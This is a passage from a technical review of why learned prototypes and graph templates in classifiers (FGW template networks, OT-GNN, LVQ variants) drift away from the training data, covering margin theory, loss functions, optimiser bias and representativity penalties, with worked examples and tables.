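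*Exploiting Edge Features in Graphs with Fused Network Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* (2023) gives an example of atoms that enclose the data. The experiment generated a dataset by mixing three 20-node graphs in random proportions. These graphs had one, two and three densely connected blocks. A dictionary with atoms of 5, 10 and 15 nodes recovered the properties of the three original graphs, so its atoms were purer than the typical mixed graph in the dataset.

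Classifiers are therefore not the only models whose learned graphs can lie at the edge of the data. But a dictionary atom is useful only if mixtures containing it resemble real graphs, while the template classifier's loss has no such condition.

Supervised, end-to-end training can also produce templates that resemble the data, so neither supervision nor end-to-end training alone explains this difference. *Learning to Predict Graphs with Fused Gromov-Wasserstein Barycenters* (Brogat-Motte, Flamary and colleagues, 2022) trains template graphs together with a neural network to predict graphs, for example to identify a molecule from its mass spectrum. The network turns the input into one weight per template, and the prediction is the graph with the smallest weighted sum of FGW distances to the templates. The loss is the FGW distance between this prediction and the correct graph. On synthetic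 data, the learned templates resembled the training graphs but had fewer nodes.

So templates can stay close to the data when the loss compares the model's output with real graphs. But the loss is not the only difference from the classifier. Brogat-Motte and colleagues also restrict their templates to edge values between 0 and 1, node features inside the convex hull of real features, and equal node weights. These templates therefore had less room to drift from the data than the classifier's, regardless of the loss.

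### Prototypes that collapse to a point

The prototypes in OT-GNN, one of the competing models in the accuracy comparison, differ from real molecules in another way. In *Optimal Transport Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Bécigneul and colleagues (2020) treat a molecule's node vectors as a cloud of points, and each prototype is a cloud of ten learned points. They compare the two clouds using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total mismatch between node features over all couplings of the points.

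During training, the points of a prototype often moved together, sometimes until they coincided. If they all end up at the same point $q$, every coupling with a molecule's $n$ node vectors $h_v$ costs the same:

$$\frac1n\sum_{v}\|h_v-q\|^2=\|\bar h-q\|^2+\frac1n\sum_v\|h_v-\bar h\|^2$$

Here $\bar h$ is the molecule's average node vector. The prototype affects only the first term, so the matching reduces to a comparison with that average. Interpreted as a molecule, a collapsed prototype would have atoms that are all equivalent, like the six carbons in benzene, but few drug-like molecules have this structure.

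Once points collapse to the same place, gradient descent cannot separate them, because they receive identical updates. Most collapses were partial, with clusters of points merging inside a prototype. Chen and colleagues speculate that copying ordinary averaging was the easiest nearby improvement.

To prevent this, they added a contrastive regulariser, an extra training term that rewards prototypes for which the best coupling is clearly better than the alternatives. For each best coupling $T^*$, they generated ten worse ones, five at random and five by shuffling the columns of $T^*$. Training then maximises

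$$\log\frac{e^{-W(T^*)}}{e^{-W(T^*)}+\sum_{T}e^{-W(T)}}$$

where $W(T)$ is the cost of coupling $T$ and the sum runs over the ten alternatives. For a fully collapsed prototype all eleven costs are equal, so the fraction is 1/11 and its logarithm is about −2.4. If the best coupling is much cheaper than the rest, the logarithm approaches zero.

The regulariser did spread the points out. In a plot of two runs with the same random seed, both the prototypes and the points of a real molecule were more scattered with it than without it. It also roughly doubled training time and, as the table shows, changed the predictions little. ESOL and Lipophilicity are scored by prediction error, where lower is better, and BACE and BBBP by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

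| Model | ESOL (error) | Lipophilicity (error) | BACE (AUC) | BBBP (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point clouds, no regulariser | 0.616 | 0.615 | 0.870 | 0.920 |
| Point clouds with regulariser | 0.605 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.920 |
| Single-point prototypes | 0.611 | 0.580 | 0.865 | 0.918 |
| Same graph network, no prototypes | 0.635 | 0.646 | 0.865 | 0.915 |

The regulariser's gains are smaller than the standard deviations between runs. Prototypes designed as single points did best on Lipophilicity, which measures how a compound divides between octanol and water. Good predictions are therefore little evidence that a prototype has the internal structure of a molecule.

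Spreading the points out does not make a prototype realistic either, because the regulariser does not compare a prototype's shape with a real molecule's. Chen and colleagues examined a model with ten regularised prototypes by listing the test molecules closest to each. One prototype was closest to most of the molecules. Of the others, one was closest to insoluble molecules with rings and another to more soluble ones. Such lists help a chemist guess what a prototype responds to, but they do not show that it resembles a real molecule, because even a prototype far from all the data has nearest molecules.

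### Later evidence

Later work adds little evidence about what learned template graphs look like. *GLNCD*, by Deng, Fu and colleagues, uses learnable prototype graphs and FGW distances to classify graphs from known classes and group those from new ones. The conference slides report accuracy and speed but do not show a learned prototype. The POT tutorial by Mazelet and Flamary, which has the linear readout that the PTC experiments lacked, plots the classified graphs by their distances to the templates but does not show the templates.

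The main counter-evidence is still Wang and Fan's MUTAG plot, which is better designed than the PTC plot in one respect. Wang and Fan computed distances between all pairs of objects, including both graphs and prototypes, and ran t-SNE on the whole table. Every object in the table is at distance zero from itself, so the prototypes get no special position. The training loss can also include a term that pushes the prototypes of different classes apart, which makes it more notable that the prototypes ended up among the graphs.

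Wang and Fan's similarity measure may help explain the result. It uses a Gaussian kernel, which falls to almost zero at long range, so a prototype far from all the data would have almost no similarity to any graph and could not help separate the classes. An FGW distance keeps growing as a template's features move away from the data, and a distant template can still distinguish between molecules. The two plots come from different models, datasets and projection methods, so the plots alone do not show which difference matters. Applying Wang and Fan's method to FGW templates, with some sampled molecules as a control, would be a fairer test of whether the templates move away from the data.

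## Why the training loss lets templates leave the data

Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues initialized every template as a training graph, so training must have made the final ones unrealistic. Since the loss depends only on the probabilities of the correct labels, a template can change in any way that doesn't lower them, even if it stops resembling a molecule. The same is true of prototypes that are plain vectors, for which the effect can be calculated by hand.

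### Different prototypes with the same predictions

Suppose a classifier has two prototypes, $w_+$ and $w_-$, and gives each input $x$ the label of the nearer one. Subtracting the two squared distances gives

$$\|x-w_-\|^2-\|x-w_+\|^2=2\,(w_+-w_-)\cdot x-\big(\|w_+\|^2-\|w_-\|^2\big)$$

The term $\|x\|^2$ appears in both distances and cancels, so the input gets the label "+" when $(w_+-w_-)\cdot x$ is greater than $(\|w_+\|^2-\|w_-\|^2)/2$. This is a linear classifier with weight vector $w_+-w_-$ and a fixed threshold. Biehl, Ghosh and Hammer (2007), in *Dynamics and Generalization Ability of LVQ Algorithms*, point out this equivalence for learning vector quantization (LVQ), an older family of methods for training prototypes.

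The two prototypes affect the labels only through the boundary between them, and many pairs share a boundary. The prototypes (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have the weight vector (2, 0) and threshold 0, so the boundary is the vertical axis. The prototypes (50, 7) and (−50, 7) have the weight vector (100, 0) and threshold 0, so they give the same boundary, the same label for every input, and therefore the same accuracy. If the data lie within a few units of the origin, the first pair could be typical examples, but the second pair is far from every example. Any point off the boundary can serve as one prototype if the other is its mirror image.

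Cross-entropy also depends on how confident the classifier is, so the classifier must give each class a score. A common choice is the negative squared distance to the class's prototype, which a softmax function converts to probabilities. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) shows that this model is also linear, with weights $2c_k$ and an added constant $-\|c_k\|^2$ for a class with prototype $c_k$. A freely learned prototype can drift away from the examples, but the prototypes in those networks cannot, because each is the average of a few examples in latent space.

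Some movements leave even the probabilities unchanged. Sliding the pair (1, 0) and (−1, 0) along the boundary to (1, 7) and (−1, 7) changes a point's squared distances to both prototypes by the same amount, so the softmax output stays the same. With more prototypes, the same holds if they all shift together in a direction perpendicular to every difference between them. The differences among 15 prototypes span at most 14 dimensions, so in a 40-dimensional latent space the prototypes can shift together in at least 26 independent directions without changing the probabilities.

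The loss is flat in these directions, so gradient descent leaves the prototypes roughly where they started along them. The starting point therefore matters. The original template network starts from real graphs, whereas the POT layer starts from random numbers. The algebra is exact only for Euclidean distances, but with other distances too, a loss that measures only predictions cannot correct a feature that doesn't affect them.

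### Two kinds of margin

Moving the prototypes straight apart, from (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (50, 0) and (−50, 0), is different. The labels stay the same, but the classifier's margin can change, depending on which margin one measures. Crammer, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues, in *Margin Analysis of the LVQ Algorithm*, distinguish two:

- The sample margin, the kind mentioned earlier, is the distance from an example to the decision boundary.
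- The hypothesis margin is the distance that the classifier itself can move, meaning how far every prototype can shift at once, before an example's label changes.

They prove that the hypothesis margin of an example $x$ is half the difference between two distances:

$$\theta=\tfrac12\big(\|x-\mu_{\text{other}}\|-\|x-\mu_{\text{same}}\|\big)$$

Here $\mu_{\text{same}}$ is the nearest prototype with the correct label and $\mu_{\text{other}}$ is the nearest with a different label. They also prove that the sample margin is never smaller than the hypothesis margin.

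Take the example (1, 2) and the prototypes $(a,0)$ and $(-a,0)$, where the first prototype has the correct label. The sample margin is 1 for every positive $a$, because the boundary does not move. At $a=1$ the distances are 2 and 2.83, so the hypothesis margin is 0.41. At $a=10$ they are 9.22 and 11.18, and the margin is 0.98. The margin grows because a small shift in one prototype tilts the boundary less when the prototypes are far apart. Moving them farther apart soon adds little, since the hypothesis margin can never exceed 1.

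Crammer and colleagues also derive a bound on the error rate for new data. It depends on the number of prototypes, the size of the training set and the share of examples with a small hypothesis margin, among other things. None of its terms measures how close the prototypes are to the data, so in this theory realistic prototypes have no advantage over unrealistic ones with the same margin.

Crammer and colleagues also derive the form of the best prototypes by setting the derivative of a margin-based loss to zero. Each prototype is a weighted sum of training examples, with weights that add up to one. Examples of the prototype's own class and examples of other classes enter with opposite signs, so some weights can be negative. Because the convex hull of the examples allows only non-negative weights, the prototype can lie outside it. Suppose that on a line the prototype's own class has an example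 at 2 and the other class has one at −1. With weights of 1.5 and −0.5, the prototype lies at $1.5\times2-0.5\times(-1)=3.5$. It is an exaggerated version of its class, farther from the other class than the real example is.

This result also limits the exaggeration. A pixel that is black in every training image must be black in the prototype too, because a weighted sum of zeros is zero. A prototype that is optimal in this sense can overstate the differences between real examples, but it can't contain features that no example has.

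### Why cross-entropy favours distant prototypes

The hypothesis margin levels off, but cross-entropy with squared distances as scores does not. In the example with the point (1, 2) and the prototypes $(\pm a,0)$, the two class scores differ by $4a$, so the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-4a})$. This keeps falling towards zero as the prototypes move apart but never reaches it.

The last column of the table gives the loss under a different formula for turning distances into probabilities, taken from *Distance-Ratio-Based Formulation for Metric Learning* (Kim, Parviainen and Malde, 2022). The formula makes each class's probability proportional to $1/d^{\rho}$, where $d$ is the distance to that class's prototype. The table uses $\rho=2$.

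| $a$ | Hypothesis margin | Loss with squared distances | Loss with distance ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.018 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.0003 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.98 | $4\times10^{-18}$ | 0.52 |
| 50 | 1.00 | $10^{-87}$ | 0.65 |

With distance ratios, the loss is lowest at $a\approx2.2$. Prototypes that are too far away give a higher loss, because an example is then almost equally far from both. If the prototypes could also move vertically, the correct one could match the example exactly and bring the loss to zero.

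Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference with an input at distance 1 from the correct prototype and 2 from the wrong one. With squared distances, the loss is 0.0486, and doubling both distances reduces it to 0.000006 even though their ratio is unchanged. With ratios, the loss is 0.223 in both cases. They also show that with squared distances the classifier is not most confident at the prototype itself. In the two-prototype example with $a=1$, the score difference is 4 for an input at the prototype, (1, 0), and 12 for an input farther away at (3, 0), so the classifier is more confident about the second input.

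The forces on a single prototype explain why it moves outwards. Suppose each class has one example, at (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The example at (1, 2) belongs to the prototype's class and attracts it, while the other repels it, each with a force proportional to its distance from the prototype. Once the prototype's horizontal position $a$ exceeds 1, the attraction pulls it back in proportion to $a-1$ and the repulsion pushes it outwards in proportion to $a+1$. The repulsion is always stronger, so the prototype moves past its own example and keeps going. The vertical forces cancel, so the prototype stays at height 0 even though both examples are at height 2.

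The movement slows sharply because both forces shrink as the classifier becomes more confident. Starting from $a=1$, gradient descent on the average loss with a learning rate of 0.1 reaches about 1.7 after a thousand steps, 3.4 after a million and 5.1 after a billion. Reaching $a=10$ would take about $3\times10^{17}$ steps. So although the loss has no minimum at any finite distance, a training run of ordinary length moves the templates only a short distance.

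Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove a general version of this for linear classifiers. Their theorem assumes that the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some linear classifier labels every example correctly. The loss then has no finite minimum, and the weight vector after $t$ steps of gradient descent is

$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t)$$

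where $\hat w$ points in the direction with the largest sample margin and $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly than $\log t$. The weights therefore grow without limit while their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier. This happens even though the loss does not mention a margin. As the weights grow, examples far from the boundary contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the nearest ones end up determining the direction.

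Soudry and colleagues' theorem is the strongest support for the idea that training exaggerates templates to maximise a margin, but it doesn't cover templates. In their setting, gradient descent adjusts the weight vector directly, whereas a prototype affects both the weights and the threshold. They extend the result to several classes and to a single layer of a deep network under restrictive conditions. In the template network, the closest match to that single layer would be the last layer of the readout.

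Growth of this kind occurs in trained networks. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The size of its last layer's weight vector rose from 13.6 after 50 passes through the data to 27.5 after 4,000, while the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. This network had no prototypes, so the measurement supports the general mechanism but does not show its effect on templates.

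### Changing the loss

If the loss is responsible, a loss with a finite minimum should give more recognisable prototypes. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*. Their harmonic loss uses the same $1/d^n$ formula as Kim and colleagues' ratios. They first trained a single layer to separate two points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The weights kept growing with ordinary cross-entropy but levelled off with harmonic loss.

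They then trained single-layer networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Accuracy was 92.50 percent with cross-entropy and 92.49 percent with harmonic loss. The harmonic weights looked like images of the ten digits, and almost all the weights near the edge of the picture were close to zero. The cross-entropy weights did not look like digits, and many background weights were not zero. Baek and colleagues attribute this to cross-entropy's lack of any incentive to shrink irrelevant weights, which is the flatness described above.

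This is good evidence that equally accurate classifiers can store very different objects, depending on the loss, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a finite minimum. Baek and colleagues' cross-entropy network computed inner products with its weights, while the harmonic one computed distances, so the networks differed in more than how they turned scores into probabilities. There was also no particular reason to expect weights for inner products to look like digits.

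*Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues, 2026) extends harmonic loss to other distances and reports a proof that a finite minimum exists for any distance that doubles when all the coordinates double. The FGW distance quadruples instead, but its square root would have this property. Even then, the proof would not apply without a change in design, because the template network passes its distances to a general readout rather than comparing their ratios.

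### The effect of the optimiser

Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues trained with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so a parameter with a tiny gradient can move almost as fast as one with a large gradient.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that, for linear classifiers, Adam approaches the largest margin relative to the biggest single weight, rather than to the overall length of the weight vector. Once one weight is large, others can grow to the same size without reducing this kind of margin. If the result carried over to templates, numbers that barely affect the prediction could drift about as far as the ones that matter, making a template look stranger than the classification task requires. This is an inference that no one has tested on templates.

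To avoid dividing by zero, Adam adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the running average, $10^{-8}$ by default in PyTorch. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that Adam moves towards the margin based on the biggest weight while the gradients are much larger than $\epsilon$. Once they are much smaller, Adam behaves like gradient descent and slowly turns towards the ordinary Euclidean margin. If the step size shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, the first phase lasts on the order of $(\log(1/\epsilon))^2$ steps, but reaching a given Euclidean margin can take a number of steps that grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$.

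At the end of the first phase, the size of the weights is of order $\log(1/\epsilon)$. By Soudry and colleagues' formula, plain gradient descent would need a number of steps that grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$ to make them that large. Adam can therefore produce large weights much sooner, so noticeable drift in a short training run is more plausible than the slow gradient-descent example suggests.

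These proofs for Adam assume that every step uses the whole training set. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that with one example per step, Adam can instead approach the Euclidean margin on some datasets. Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues used batches of 128 graphs, which neither case covers, so we can't use these results to predict which margin their templates would favour. On separable data, though, any optimiser must make a linear classifier's weights large to bring its loss close to zero.

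### A template works like a filter

The same reasoning extends to graphs, because expanding the squares in the FGW cost splits the distance into three parts:

$$\mathrm{FGW}_\alpha=A(\text{input})+B(\text{template})-2M(\text{input},\text{template})$$

The first two parts depend on one graph each. $A$ is a weighted sum of the input's squared edge values and squared features, and $B$ is the same sum for the template. Only the third part compares the graphs. It contains the best match score,

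$$M=\max_T\Big[\alpha\sum_{i,j,k,l}C_{ij}\,\bar C_{kl}\,T_{ik}T_{jl}+(1-\alpha)\sum_{i,k}(f_i\cdot\bar f_k)\,T_{ik}\Big]$$

Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues expand the cost in this way in their supplement. The readout can cancel $B$ because it is the same for every input. $A$ is the same for every template, so it drops out when the readout subtracts one distance from another. That leaves $M$, which, for a fixed coupling, multiplies the input's numbers by the template's numbers and adds up the results.

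A filter in an image network does the same with a patch of pixels and a table of weights. The main difference is that the FGW solver first finds the node alignment that gives the highest score. A filter can be useful without looking like a picture. For example, one that detects vertical edges has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, while pixel brightness in a photograph is never negative. Likewise, a template can respond to a useful pattern without being an example of that pattern.

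OT-GNN makes this substitution explicitly. It starts from a standard network layer, which takes the inner product of a molecule's pooled embedding with each row of a weight matrix. It then replaces each row with a learned point cloud, and the inner product with the cost of the best coupling. Squared distances and negative inner products give the same best couplings, so each prototype has the same function as a row of weights.

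The match score also shows why scaling up a template can help. Multiplying every edge value and feature in a template by $s$ multiplies $M$ by $s$ and leaves the best coupling by match score unchanged. If two inputs have different match scores, the difference between their distances to the template eventually grows in proportion to $s$, so a larger template separates them more, just as larger weights make a linear classifier more confident.

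The earlier two-node example, with its distance of $(d-c)^2/2$, gives concrete numbers. For inputs of length 1 and 2, the gap between their distances to a template with edge value $c$ is

$$\left|\frac{(1-c)^2}{2}-\frac{(2-c)^2}{2}\right|=|c-1.5|$$

A template with $c=1$ is identical to the first input, and the gap between its distances to the two inputs is 0.5. With $c=10$, the distances are 40.5 and 32, so the gap is 8.5. The worst choice is the average of the two inputs, $c=1.5$, which is equally far from both and cannot separate them. The most typical template can therefore be the least useful to a classifier that relies on differences between distances. Inside the convex hull of the data, between 1 and 2, the gap never exceeds 0.5, but it grows without limit as the template moves away from the hull.

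Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues' conjecture refers to the margin between classes in the space of these distances. That margin can grow without limit, but part of the growth is only a change of scale. Suppose one class has edges of length 1 and 1.2, and the other has edges of length 1.8 and 2. Moving the template from $c=2$ to $c=10$ widens the gap between the classes from 0.3 to 5.1, but it also widens the spread within the first class from 0.18 to 1.78. The ratio of gap to spread improves from 1.7 to 2.9 and can never exceed 3. As with the hypothesis margin, most of the improvement in this ratio comes from the first part of the move.

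The limits on a template's values determine which parts of it this affects. In the original network, a shortest-path entry can reach 10, but an adjacency entry cannot exceed 1. For an adjacency entry $c$, the gap between inputs with and without a bond is $|c-0.5|$, which is largest at 0 and 1, the values that real molecules have. Separating the classes more widely would therefore push individual edges toward 0 or 1 and away from fractional values. If the PTC drawings show adjacency templates, their grey edges need another explanation. One possibility is that the solver matches the same template edge with a bond in some molecules and with no bond in others.

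Feature values have no such limit. If carbon atoms have the value 1 and other atoms have 0, a template value of 1 gives squared differences of 0 for carbon and 1 for other atoms, which are 1 apart. A template value of 5 gives 16 and 25, which are 9 apart. In adjacency templates, exaggeration should therefore appear mainly in the features, or in combinations of bonds that no molecule has.

### What holds templates back

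The loss allows unrealistic templates and often favours them, but it does not require them, because a classifier can also become more confident by increasing its readout weight. A gap of 0.5 with a readout weight of 17 gives the same score difference as a gap of 8.5 with a weight of 1, and in the first case the template can stay identical to a real graph.

In practice, end-to-end training changes both the template and the readout weight. Suppose the readout multiplies the distance by a single weight $u$ and adds a constant, and that the constant is always at its best value. The score difference between the two inputs is then $u(c-1.5)$ for $c$ above 1.5. Under gradient descent with very small steps and equal learning rates, $u^2-(c-1.5)^2$ stays constant. If training starts from $u=0.5$ and $c=2$, where the template is a copy of the second input, $u$ and $c-1.5$ stay equal as they grow. When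 the score difference reaches 8.5, $u$ is 2.9 and $c$ is 4.4. The template is then well outside the data, but it has moved less than half as far as it would have with $u$ fixed at 1, where $c$ would have reached 10.

A readout with several layers has more weights that can grow, so the model should rely even less on the template. This counts against the suggestion that a non-linear readout explains the unrealistic templates, because non-linearity gives the model more ways to classify without an odd template as well as more ways to use one.

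A graph network placed before the templates can also lower the loss by enlarging all the node vectors. This increases the distances between templates and molecules but leaves their relative positions the same. Kim and colleagues measured such changes in scale when they trained image classifiers whose prototypes were averages of examples. With the smaller of their two networks, rescaling made up significantly more of each update under squared distances than under distance ratios. So networks of at least some designs do lower the loss through rescaling, which doesn't make any prototype less typical.

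The unlimited outward drift also depends on separable training data. If one in ten points at each of (1, 2) and (−1, 2) in the earlier example has the wrong label, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives the usual label a probability of 0.9, which happens at $a=0.55$. The prototypes are then closer to the boundary than the examples are, so label noise can make them less distinctive instead of exaggerated. This may matter little for the template network, since Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues note that most models in their benchmark can fit the training set perfectly.

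Weight decay, a common extra training term that pulls parameters towards zero, would give the loss a finite minimum and limit how far templates can drift. However, it would not pull them towards the data. A template whose features are all close to zero is no more a molecule than one whose features are huge. The loss that Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues state does not include weight decay.

Stopping training early has a similar effect. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove that, for smooth convex problems, the weights at each stage of gradient descent roughly match those from training with some strength of penalty on their squared size. The sizes of the two weight vectors differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and their directions by at most 45 degrees. Template training is not convex, so the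 guarantee does not apply, but a short run still gives the templates less time to drift. On PTC, 500 passes in batches of 128 amount to only about 1,500 updates.

Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues also checked accuracy on validation data every five passes and kept the best version, which could have stopped the drift sooner, depending on how accuracy changed late in training. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the validation loss rose from its lowest value of 0.52 after 50 passes to 1.18 after 4,000, while the validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent. Choosing by accuracy would therefore have kept the late network, whose weights were twice as large, instead of the early one with the lowest loss. Selecting templates by accuracy can likewise favour the versions that have drifted furthest.

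## The same effect in vectors, time series and images

Prototypes also drift away from the data in models much simpler than the template network. In learning vector quantization (LVQ), each prototype is a plain vector, so researchers can calculate exactly where the prototypes end up and how accurate the resulting classifier is. LVQ researchers have also tested directly whether keeping prototypes typical of the data lowers accuracy, which Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues did not do for their templates.

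### How LVQ moves its prototypes

Teuvo Kohonen introduced learning vector quantization (LVQ) in the late 1980s. *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Nova and Estévez, 2015) reports that 665 journal articles had mentioned it in their titles or abstracts by November 2013. An LVQ classifier stores one or more labelled prototypes per class and gives each input the label of the nearest one. Training moves prototypes after each labelled example.

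The original rule, LVQ1, moves only the prototype nearest to the example. The prototype moves towards the example if their labels agree and away from it if they differ. A later rule, LVQ2.1, moves two prototypes at each step, the nearest one with the correct label, $w^+$, and the nearest one with a wrong label, $w^-$:

$$w^+\leftarrow w^++\varepsilon\,(x-w^+),\qquad w^-\leftarrow w^--\varepsilon\,(x-w^-)$$

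Here $x$ is the example and $\varepsilon$ is a small step size. The update pushes the wrong prototype $w^-$ further when it is already far from the example. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it moves 1 unit away from distance 10, but 10 units away from distance 100. LVQ2.1 therefore updates only when the example falls in a window around the decision boundary. For a typical window width of 0.2, the distance to the nearer prototype must be at least two-thirds of the distance to the farther one.

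LVQ has a reputation for being interpretable, but whether its prototypes are typical of the data depends on the training rule and the data. Nova and Estévez contrast LVQ with support vector machines, which store the training examples closest to the boundary. They write that these support vectors are extreme values, "while LVQ prototypes are typical vectors".

### Where the prototypes end up

Biehl and colleagues analysed two prototypes, one per class, trained on two overlapping Gaussian clusters. The points in each cluster spread around a centre in a bell-shaped pattern, equally in every direction. Each training step uses a new random example. With very many dimensions, the randomness averages out, and seven numbers describing the prototypes' lengths and positions follow exact differential equations. Simulations with only 100 dimensions matched the equations well.

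Biehl and colleagues removed the window from LVQ2.1 to study the algorithm in its simplest form. The table shows results from their equations for two clusters that each have a standard deviation of 1, with centres 1.41 apart and 80 percent of the examples in one class. The calculation assumes very small steps and prototypes that start at the origin, which is equally far from both centres. The last column gives the distance from the rarer class's prototype to the centre of that class's cluster.

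| Prototypes | Error on new examples | Distance from own centre |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible linear boundary | 15.8% | – |
| LVQ1, fully trained | 16.7% | 1.5 |
| Unrestricted LVQ2.1, stopped at its best point | 17.3% | 2.4 |
| Unrestricted LVQ2.1, trained indefinitely | 20.0% | no limit |
| Fixed at the two cluster centres | 24.0% | 0 |

Unrestricted LVQ2.1 diverges because four out of five examples push the rarer class's prototype away, more than the fifth can offset. Eventually every input gets the common class's label, so the error rate equals the rarer class's share of the data. The common class's prototype does settle, 0.47 beyond its own class's centre, at 1.33 times that centre minus 0.33 times the other class's centre. Crammer and colleagues derived this form, a weighted sum with one negative weight, for prototypes with the best margin.

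LVQ1 does far better, and Biehl and colleagues found that its error was close to the optimum across a range of class proportions. But its prototypes are not typical either. The prototype for the rarer class ends up 1.5 from the centre of that class, which is more than the distance between the two class centres.

The most typical prototypes, placed exactly at the cluster centres, have the highest error in the table. They do worse than a classifier that ignores the input and always predicts the common class. The boundary runs halfway between the prototypes, but when one class is four times as common, the best boundary is much closer to the rarer class, and here it lies slightly beyond that class's centre. A prototype at that centre is therefore on the wrong side of the best boundary, so typicality and accuracy conflict.

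When the classes are equally common, the conflict disappears, because prototypes at the centres give the best possible boundary, with an error of 24.0 percent. Unrestricted LVQ2.1 reaches the same error, but both of its prototypes move infinitely far from the data. Prototypes can therefore drift away from the data even when this brings no gain in accuracy.

Early stopping improves accuracy more than it improves the prototypes' resemblance to the data. At the best stopping point, the prototype of the rarer class is already 2.4 from the centre of its class. The 17.3 percent figure is also optimistic, because finding that point requires knowing the true error at every step. Biehl and colleagues found that a less favourable starting position made the best achievable error much worse.

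They report that, in preliminary results, windows helped LVQ2.1 only a little and needed careful tuning. Updating the two prototypes only after a misclassification stopped the divergence, but when one class was much more common than the other, the error could exceed that of always predicting the common class. Adding a well-chosen window to this rule reduced the error drastically. Without the window, the final positions of the prototypes depended on the starting point and the step size, although the final error did not depend on the step size. A stable training rule can therefore leave the prototypes in more or less arbitrary places.

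### Adding typicality to the loss

Modern versions of LVQ minimise or maximise an explicit cost. Hammer, Nebel and colleagues (2014), in *Generative versus Discriminative Prototype Based Classification*, asked whether two of these costs favour representativity, meaning prototypes that resemble the data of their class. Generalized LVQ (GLVQ) minimises

$$E_{\text{GLVQ}}=\sum_j\Phi(r_j),\qquad r_j=\frac{d_j^+-d_j^-}{d_j^++d_j^-}$$

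where $d_j^+$ is the squared distance from example $x_j$ to the nearest prototype with the correct label, $d_j^-$ is the squared distance to the nearest one with a wrong label, and $\Phi$ is an increasing function. The fraction is negative when the classification is correct. Doubling every distance leaves it unchanged, so moving all the prototypes outwards does not keep lowering the cost.

With two classes and one prototype each, the fraction in the GLVQ cost equals $1-2p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label under Kim and colleagues' distance ratios with $\rho=2$. The GLVQ cost in the earlier example with the point (1, 2) is therefore also lowest when the prototypes are about 2.2 from the boundary. Hammer and colleagues expect GLVQ to tend mildly towards representative prototypes, because a small $d_j^+$ keeps prototypes near their class and the denominator favours prototypes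 within the data.

Robust soft LVQ (RSLVQ) places a Gaussian bell around each prototype and maximises the log-probability of the correct labels:

$$E_{\text{RSLVQ}}=\sum_j\log p(y_j\mid x_j)$$

If all the Gaussians have the same width, the RSLVQ objective is cross-entropy with squared distances as scores, apart from the sign and a scale factor, so it also favours distant prototypes on separable data. Hammer and colleagues write that RSLVQ favours representative prototypes only if they improve classification, and that its prototypes can lie outside the convex hull of the data.

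They then added a term for representativity to both costs:

$$E=(1-\alpha)\,E_{\text{discr}}+\alpha\,E_{\text{repr}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the FGW distance. At $\alpha=0$ the model is trained only to classify, and at $\alpha=1$ it is trained only to represent each class. For GLVQ, $E_{\text{repr}}$ is the sum of the squared distances $d_j^+$. For RSLVQ, it is the log-likelihood of the examples under the Gaussians of their own class.

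To measure the result, Hammer and colleagues compared the prototypes with the class means $\mu_c$:

$$R=\frac1C\sum_{c}\frac{\sum_{j\in c}d_j^+}{\sum_{j\in c}d(x_j,\mu_c)}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. They used one prototype per class. If both distances are squared, $R$ is 1 when every prototype is at its class mean, and it increases as the prototypes move away.

$R$ measures how average a prototype is, not how realistic it is. Suppose one class has examples at (1, −2) and (1, 8), and the other has examples at (−1, 2) and (−1, −8). Prototypes at the class means, (1, 3) and (−1, −3), have $R=1$ but misclassify two of the four examples. Prototypes at (2.1, 1) and (−2.1, −1) classify all four correctly and have $R=1.2$. They lie outside the convex hull of the data, since every example has a first coordinate of 1 or −1. A real example used as the prototype of its class would have $R=2$,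 so by this measure an impossible object can look more representative than a real one.

### Gaussian clusters and meat spectra

Hammer and colleagues first trained each model with $\alpha=1$, to spread the prototypes over the data, and then gradually changed $\alpha$ to the value being tested. On a dataset of two overlapping Gaussian clusters in the plane, accuracy barely changed with $\alpha$ for either method. The RSLVQ prototypes stayed near the class centres even at $\alpha=0$, when the training objective did not reward this.

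This fits the earlier argument about separable data, because overlapping clusters are not separable. RSLVQ could also adjust the widths of its Gaussians. When the data are Gaussian, a good description of each class also gives nearly the best boundary between the classes.

The other dataset, Tecator, contains 215 spectra of meat samples, each measured at 100 wavelengths between 850 and 1050 nanometres. The task is to predict fat content. As $\alpha$ increased, accuracy fell and representativity rose. With $\alpha=0$, the prototypes had a distinctive shape with "no resemblance to spectra as observed in the data", while with $\alpha=1$ they looked like class averages.

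Tecator is the clearest demonstration of the conflict on real data, because Hammer and colleagues changed only the weight between the two goals. The demonstration is small, with a single dataset and one prototype per class. The results probably differ from those on the Gaussian data because each spectrum has 100 numbers and there are at most 215 spectra. A linear boundary can often separate such training data completely, which removes the natural limit on exaggeration. Spectra also tend to share an overall shape, so the class means may differ mostly in ways that don't help to predict fat.

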